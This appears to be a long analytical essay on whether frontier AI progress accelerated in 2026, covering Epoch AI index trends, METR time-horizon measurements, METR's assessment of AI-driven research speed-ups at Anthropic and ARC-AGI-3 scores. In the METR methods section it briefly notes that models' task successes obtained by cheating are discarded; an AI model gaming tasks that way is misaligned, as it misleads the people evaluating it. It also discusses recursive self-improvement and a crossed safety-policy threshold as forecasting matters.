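Opus 4.8 was about three months behind the trend. Twelve days later, Fable 5 scored 4.75 points higher, which put it slightly ahead of the trend. Customers who used only Anthropic's models got about four months' worth of progress in those twelve days, but customers who already had GPT-5.5 Pro gained less than one point on the index by switching to Fable 5.

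From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic released eight models that each beat its previous best on the public index. A line through their scores also rises by 14.0 points a year, but from a lower level, and it predicts a score of 158.0 for Fable 5. The model scored 4.5 points higher, which put it almost four months ahead of the line. Based on how far the earlier models strayed from the line, nine out of ten new models should score between 154.8 and 161.2, so Fable 5 was an outlier for Anthropic. That conclusion is less secure because Fable 5's own score is uncertain by about three points either way, and because starting the line at a different Claude model would change the prediction.

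Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch AI's table, so it is harder to tell whether it was also close to the industry's trend. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's internal scores to the public scale, and the jump looked less impressive after the conversion. But at least one converted score, for the older Claude 3 Opus, did not match the number Epoch AI had published, so the conversion may contain errors.

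A rough version of this test is possible with Epoch AI's later data. Anthropic's record-setting models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 improved by 13.7 points a year on the public index, close to the 13.6 points a year in Anthropic's own analysis. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, a lead of 5.8 points over Anthropic's old trend line would have given Mythos Preview a public score of about 161 on 7 April, when the industry's trend line had reached 159.5. On this estimate, Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's trend but only six weeks ahead of the industry's. It would have held the record until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro about two weeks later.

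The estimate depends on two sets of benchmarks that measure somewhat different things. Anthropic may train its models more heavily on the skills that its internal tests cover, in which case the AECI would overstate the jump. The public index could understate the jump, since it does not adjust for Claude models being stronger at coding than their overall score implies. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 may also have affected Fable 5's public score.

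The industry's trend is more useful than a company's own trend for forecasting AGI, because the first AGI will arrive when any company builds it. A company that catches up with its rivals does not by itself bring that day closer. Anthropic's jump past its own trend could still matter if it came from a new method that other companies could copy or that would keep producing unusually large gains, but we can't tell whether it did from the model's distance above the trend line.

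### The scores of November 2026

The clearest sign that models had moved above the earlier trend came in the autumn. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its main rival at the time was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. About a week later, the highest score on the public index was 173. Epoch AI's September line, extended to 19 November, reaches 168.3, so the best model was 4.7 points above the line, or about four months ahead of the trend. If a model released earlier in the autumn had set the record, its lead at release would have been larger.

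A lead of that size is still compatible with the old trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record holder in mid-November is 164.7 to 174.4, and the new model's score of 173 is near the top. The range is wide because the last model used to fit the trend line, Fable 5, came out more than five months earlier, and small errors in the slope become larger errors in the forecast over time.

The scores also changed between September and November. GPT-5.2 went from 153.3 to 155 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 150.0 to 152, while GPT-5 Pro gained less than a point and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. The two anchors are still at 130 and 150. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds new results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. It also appears to have changed its statistical method. In September it estimated uncertainty by recalculating the index on 500 resampled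 versions of the data. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once.

Comparing a November score with the September line therefore mixes two slightly different scales. If the recalculation added two points to the top score, as it did for Opus 4.5, the lead over the old trend shrinks to 2.7 points, or a little over two months. The recalculation could have added more than two points, because the newest models are much further from the anchors than Opus 4.5 is.

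The benchmarks also make positions at the top of the scale less certain. By late November the best score was 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Tests on which the best models get nearly everything right can no longer distinguish between them, so their positions depend more on the harder tests that remain. Strong results on a few of those could raise a model's overall score by several points.

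A fair test would put all the record holders on the current scale, fit the trend line only to those released up to June, and see where the later ones fall. One model four months ahead of that line could be an outlier, as Mythos Preview may have been. Several successive record holders from different companies, each further above the line than the last, would be much stronger evidence that the whole industry had sped up.

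## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, the research group whose data also showed a speed-up in 2024, measures ability in time rather than index points. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists have used METR's chart of rising horizons to argue that AGI is close, although the chart covers only programming and AI research.

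### From task times to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks using roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. Every task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses other evidence, such as experts' estimates. METR then runs the model about six times on each task, removes successes that came from cheating, and fits a curve to the results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

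The curve is logistic, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its index. The difference is that METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, h is its 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p(t) = 0.8, is h / 4^(1/k).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and k is 1. It has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. If k were 2, its chance of success would fall more steeply around four hours, and its 80% horizon would be two hours.

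The four hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

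Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as the same gain as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first step is much easier. Fithian let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. METR puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about an hour. Models therefore passed through this easier range in those two years, and some of the apparent speed-up may come from the scale.

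### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

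With the new suite, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The trend since 2019, for which METR kept its old estimates of the earliest models, still had a doubling time of 196 days.

This faster pace came mainly from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023 also overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 on the new one. A new model could therefore appear to be ahead of the trend on one reasonable set of tasks but not on another.

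Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

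Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, takes a similar view in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). He considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. The method works least well for judging whether one model is a leap.

### Mythos Preview at the top of the scale

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 80% success, the horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

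To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly passes. When a model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, few tasks are hard enough for it to mostly fail, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. If, to simplify, k is 1 and the estimate uses only five tasks of 32 hours each, a model that passes two of them has a horizon of 21 hours, and a model that passes three has a horizon of 48 hours. METR's real estimates are steadier because the curve also uses the shorter tasks, but the model passes nearly all of those, so they do little to limit how high its horizon could be.

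The problem began before Mythos Preview. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. That interval contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

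METR's data can still give a rough idea of whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 134 days before announcing Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A model on the trend should have reached about 10 hours by the announcement if horizons double every 131 days, or about 14 hours if they double every 89 days. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is higher than both figures, but both are well inside the estimate's interval.

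The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the pace of one doubling every 131 days. Anthropic's own index had put Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the company's trend. The interval is too wide to confirm or rule out a lead of that size.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Metavert found that, as of 6 October, METR had logged no update to its chart since 8 May. The chart therefore had no horizon for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, though both had become central to the argument about AGI.

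### A forecast of tasks that take years

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated how time horizons would grow if the model were the start of a faster trend. Horizons had been doubling about every three months. The post applied a speed-up of about three, near the middle of Anthropic's range of 1.86 to 4.3, which shortened the doubling time to one month. It also converted the jump on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings, which took the estimated horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work.

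The author did not consider this likely and thought that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The starting point of 87 hours also turned out to be too high, far above METR's upper limit of 55. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours, based on how earlier models' general capability scores related to their horizons. That is a better match, though METR's 16 hours is a minimum.

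The forecast also contains a small calendar error. Seven months from 7 April is early November, which leaves time for almost two more monthly doublings before the end of the year. The table shows how the forecast changes with the doubling time and the starting point, assuming a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Early November, starting at 16 hours | Early November, starting at 87 hours | End of December, starting at 16 hours | End of December, starting at 87 hours |
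|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2,048 hours (1 year) | 11,136 hours (5 years) | 7,100 hours (3 years) | 39,000 hours (19 years) |
| Three months | 81 hours (2 weeks) | 438 hours (11 weeks) | 122 hours (3 weeks) | 665 hours (17 weeks) |
| Four months | 54 hours (1 week) | 293 hours (7 weeks) | 74 hours (2 weeks) | 400 hours (10 weeks) |

The forecasts depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Starting at 87 hours instead of 16 makes every forecast about five times as long. Changing the doubling time from three months to one makes the November forecast 25 times as long, and the only evidence for that change was a single model's jump.

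By November, estimated task lengths were far below the forecast of doubling every month. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal index into task lengths, so this is not a direct measurement. But if horizons had doubled every month from 16 hours, his estimate would have to be about 50 times too low. The estimate is also below the 54 hours that a four-month doubling time predicts, although errors in the conversion could easily explain that smaller gap.

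OpenAI's records of its own research allow another check. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month, but a one-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of more than 100 hours by October.

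### What the tasks leave out

OpenAI's horizon of about two hours is much shorter than Todd's 30 to 40 hours, partly because the tasks differ. METR's tasks need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a large existing codebase. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project. So a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

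Most human projects that last for months involve other people, but METR's suite also had no tasks in which the model had to work with a person over several exchanges. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the model could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it could do the whole job unaided. Results from the suite cannot settle this, so forecasts of tasks that take years, like those in the table, have no clear meaning.

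Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for many jobs. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks. Horizons also differ between fields. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision.

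METR addressed some of these limits in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and concluded that these were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

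### Whether AGI has a finite horizon

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how near AGI is unless people knew what horizon AGI would have. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that it would be infinite. METR defines a task's length by how long it took the people who completed it. If an AI could do everything those people can do, its success rate would stay above 50% at every task length.

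On this view, a constant doubling time never leads to AGI, because the horizon stays finite however often it doubles. Growth would have to become superexponential, with each doubling faster than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together take 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. Kwa warns that there is little data on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Changing how quickly the doubling time shrinks can move that forecast from 2028 to 2050.

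The argument for an infinite horizon assumes that people succeed at tasks of any length. But people sometimes fail, and METR leaves their failures out when it calculates task lengths. If professionals fail more often on longer projects, an AI exactly as good as they are could have a finite 50% horizon.

Other forecasters look for a finite horizon long enough to matter. METR's original paper projected that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the January revision, suggests that a horizon of about six months would probably let AI companies double the speed of their research, with broadly human-level AI soon afterwards. A model with that horizon could help build AGI without being AGI itself. The post also says that models could master METR's whole benchmark without AGI following. In that case, even an infinite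 horizon would show only that a model could do self-contained software work of any length.

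## What causes a jump and whether it continues

The argument's third premise is that whatever caused a jump will keep improving later models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd considered several possible causes: luck, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, an unusually large training run, skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI that makes AI researchers more productive. Todd found the first three most plausible but could not rule out the others. Anthropic credited its human researchers, so another possible cause is a new method devised by people.

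### What the next two models would show

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 14 points a year on an index such as Epoch AI's, and then one model scores six points above the trend line. The company releases successors four and eight months later. The table gives their expected scores relative to the model that jumped.

| Cause of the jump | First successor | Second successor |
|---|---|---|
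| Luck | 1.3 points lower | 3.3 points higher |
| A one-off gain, then the old pace | 4.7 points higher | 9.3 points higher |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 9.3 points higher | 18.7 points higher |

A larger training run, a single new method and catching up would each produce a one-off gain, so index scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. AI-assisted research and skills that carry over to longer tasks would both raise the pace of improvement. If each improvement also speeds up the next, the successors would gain even more than the last row shows. One successor is rarely enough to distinguish a one-off gain from a doubled pace, because the two differ by less than five points at that stage and a score can be wrong by about three points in either direction. By the second successor, they differ by more than nine points.

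The successors also have to be comparable with the model that jumped. Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and scored in line with Anthropic's old trend, but it belonged to a cheaper class of model. Its score would be expected whether Mythos Preview's jump came from luck or from its size.

### Causes of a one-off gain

A jump can come from luck, which includes errors in the score and accidents of timing, such as an early announcement. Luck alone became a less plausible explanation in September, when Anthropic's new Mythos-class models were still above the old trend.

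If Anthropic was catching up, its later models should improve at the industry's pace, and the best results across all companies should not start improving faster. Fable 5 fits this explanation because it was far above Anthropic's trend but close to the industry's. Todd saw a similar pattern in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. The combined rate can rise this way even if neither company grows faster, although Anthropic's own growth did speed up in early 2026.

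A very large training run brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later. The next models improve at the old pace, or more slowly if the company cannot afford another increase of the same size. Todd took the fact that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as evidence that the model was about five times larger. But price is only a rough guide to size, since Fable 5, a model of the same class, cost less than half as much.

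Anthropic did not describe the methods behind the gains it credited to human research. Some methods produce a single jump, while others keep producing gains, as reasoning models did when they sped up progress across the industry starting in 2024. Gains from a method of the second kind should also appear in other companies' models once those companies copy or rediscover it.

### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

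To finish a project that takes weeks, a model has to plan its work and correct its own errors. Todd explains that many people expect a model that has learned to do this to manage projects of several months too. If they are right, each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, even if research did not speed up. The next two models would make unusually large gains on long tasks but ordinary gains on short questions.

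A reader of Todd's post objected that people do not learn this way. A junior software developer who can complete tasks that take several weeks with little supervision cannot necessarily plan and guide a project with a million lines of code.

As a test, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, up from one-hour tasks for Opus 4.6. That would be six months of progress in two. METR's uncertain estimate was lower, at about four hours, but that was still two doublings in two months. By October, METR's chart had no later models to compare.

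### How much AI speeds up researchers

AI-assisted research is the only cause that could make a jump self-sustaining. If such research explains Mythos Preview's own jump, the help must have come from the models Anthropic's staff used while building it, such as Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview could only help with later models.

In February, Anthropic's researchers said Opus 4.6 made them a median of 2 times and an average of 2.5 times as productive. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an informal poll on Slack. 130 employees chose to answer, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4 times as productive. A geometric mean limits the effect of a few very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 1, 4 and 16 is 4, while their ordinary average is 7.

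Todd thinks the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond. Employees also had to choose from fixed options, and the question gave an example of 1.25 times, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions, partly because many employees now do different work than they did when models were weaker.

Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report on Opus 4.6. METR found that this survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The Mythos Preview poll had more participants, but they were still judging their own productivity.

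People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a follow-up experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR considers its result a likely lower bound on the speedup.

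Speed can also rise much more than the value of the work. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times but an increase in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason is that AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth the time before. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but nine of the charts may add very little.

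Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that Mythos Preview actually raised labour productivity by a factor of about 1.6, rather than 4. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project made a similar estimate. Todd also doubted that Opus 4.6 could have doubled researchers' productivity, since it could probably automate less than half of their work. Even if AI did half the work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so researchers would be only twice as fast.

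### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company improves its models by finding better algorithms and by using more computing power to train them. Faster researchers help only with the algorithms, and they need computing power to test their ideas. A simple formula captures both limits:

P = (1 − w) + w × L^a

Here P is the pace of overall progress relative to the earlier pace, L is how many times faster researchers now work, and w is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms. The exponent a measures how much labour matters in research compared with computing power for experiments. The formula assumes that computing power keeps growing as before. If a is 0.5, researchers who work four times as fast improve algorithms only twice as fast.

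Greenblatt has suggested a value of about 0.55 for a. If two thirds of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, a labour speed-up of 1.6 gives:

P = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.6^0.55 ≈ 1.2

This matches Todd's figure. With the same values, the poll's fourfold speed-up makes overall progress 1.76 times as fast, close to Greenblatt's conversion of 1.75.

The formula also gives the speedup that Anthropic's researchers would have needed from AI to produce the jump. The company measured a rise in its pace of progress of 1.86 to 4.3 times, which would require researchers to work 4.5 to 26 times as fast. The median researcher claimed to work twice as fast with Opus 4.6. Todd therefore concluded that AI assistance had not caused the jump, even if the staff's estimates were right.

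Anthropic assumed that faster labour would help even less, and that doubling the pace of progress would require labour to be roughly 40 times as fast. On that assumption, a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. In April the company said its gains from AI were well short of a doubling and were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

### Bottlenecks outside coding

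Researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues, and AI may help less with this work than with coding. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much that matters using Anthropic's code output. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half.

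An eightfold increase in code suggests that this other work is not a strict bottleneck, as long as researchers spend their time sensibly. If it were, extra code would be useless without more of the other work. Researchers could only double that work even if coding took no time, so they would have no reason to more than double their code.

In Kwa's simplest model, coding and other work matter equally, and eight times as much code corresponds to about 2.8 times as much research output (the square root of 8). A tighter bottleneck can change this estimate only slightly, because AI must then have made coding even faster to produce that much code, and researchers can spend the time they save on other work. In one version, coding is 23 times as fast and research output is about 2.7 times as high.

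The code count is the weak point in this estimate. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the estimate of research output from 2.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write low-value code because it is now quick or fun to produce. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR disagreed. In the formula above, 2.5 times as much research labour makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

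### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much stronger evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal benchmark scores, training data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves.

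Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence cited for an acceleration was Anthropic's internal index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which suggests that part of the apparent acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

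METR could also see unreleased successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with the pace otherwise unchanged. But the unreleased models kept improving too quickly to fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

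In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord still thought a one-off gain was possible. Ord argued that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a single jump. By his estimate, allowing for that jump reduces the lasting acceleration but still leaves Anthropic progressing about 40% faster than before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

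METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so could not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

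The timing supports this view. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year. Most of what METR heard about was still assistance to human researchers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more.

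In polls taken through emoji reactions on Slack, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. With the values used above, the formula implies that a 12-fold gain in productivity would almost triple overall progress, which is well above METR's estimate.

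Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, suggests a way to reconcile the figures by working backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To double overall progress, a company would need to improve its algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up is the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough total is 10 times, not far from what the staff reported. If AI did cause most of the doubling, Anthropic's earlier requirement of 40 times was probably much too high.

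Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

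Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for stronger precautions at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

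Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's report led Greenblatt to admit having been seriously wrong.

### Google DeepMind's experience

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited more computing power and organisational investment, either of which could produce a one-off gain.

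The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), however, reports that the company's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. AI's contribution may have grown since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that did not raise the overall pace. The October report is better evidence on pace because it included a measurement. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without making faster progress.

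### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that pace won't necessarily keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Without more computing power, progress can keep accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

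Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate gain in capability produced a large increase in useful labour. The evidence on the second link is weaker. A doubling from extra labour rules out the most severe shortage of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still slow research later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which faster researchers cannot provide. Davidson raised the estimate for the third link slightly, because some recent progress had been easier than expected.

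METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

AI could ease a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill did not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

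Making a company's experiments 2.3 times as efficient would have a similar effect to giving them 2.3 times as much computing power. With Greenblatt's weights, where computing power has an exponent of 0.45, algorithms would improve about 1.45 times as fast even if researchers worked no faster, and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Both estimates depend on the company's experiments resembling the eight tasks and on its researchers currently choosing experiments no better than the recruited experts did. Anthropic's researchers may well choose better, and they already use AI to help them, so the real gain could be much smaller.

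## What test scores show about general ability and real work

The argument's fourth premise is that the tests measure the kind of general skills that AGI requires. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good case for checking this premise, because the company's president, Greg Brockman, linked the model's abilities directly to the arrival of AGI. He told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He also announced that Astra had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 test, meaning that its score of 99.9% left almost no room for improvement.

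### What a model must do in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. A model gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, see what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. The games require only basic ideas such as objects and space, so training on a lot of text helps a model little.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the organisation compares models with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that needs many more actions than the baseline loses points, even if it finishes the level.

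People can solve every game in the test, but a typical person does not solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore well above an average person's.

Earlier models had scored very low. When ARC Prize launched the test in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model before Astra, scored 7.8%.

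### Two scores for the same model

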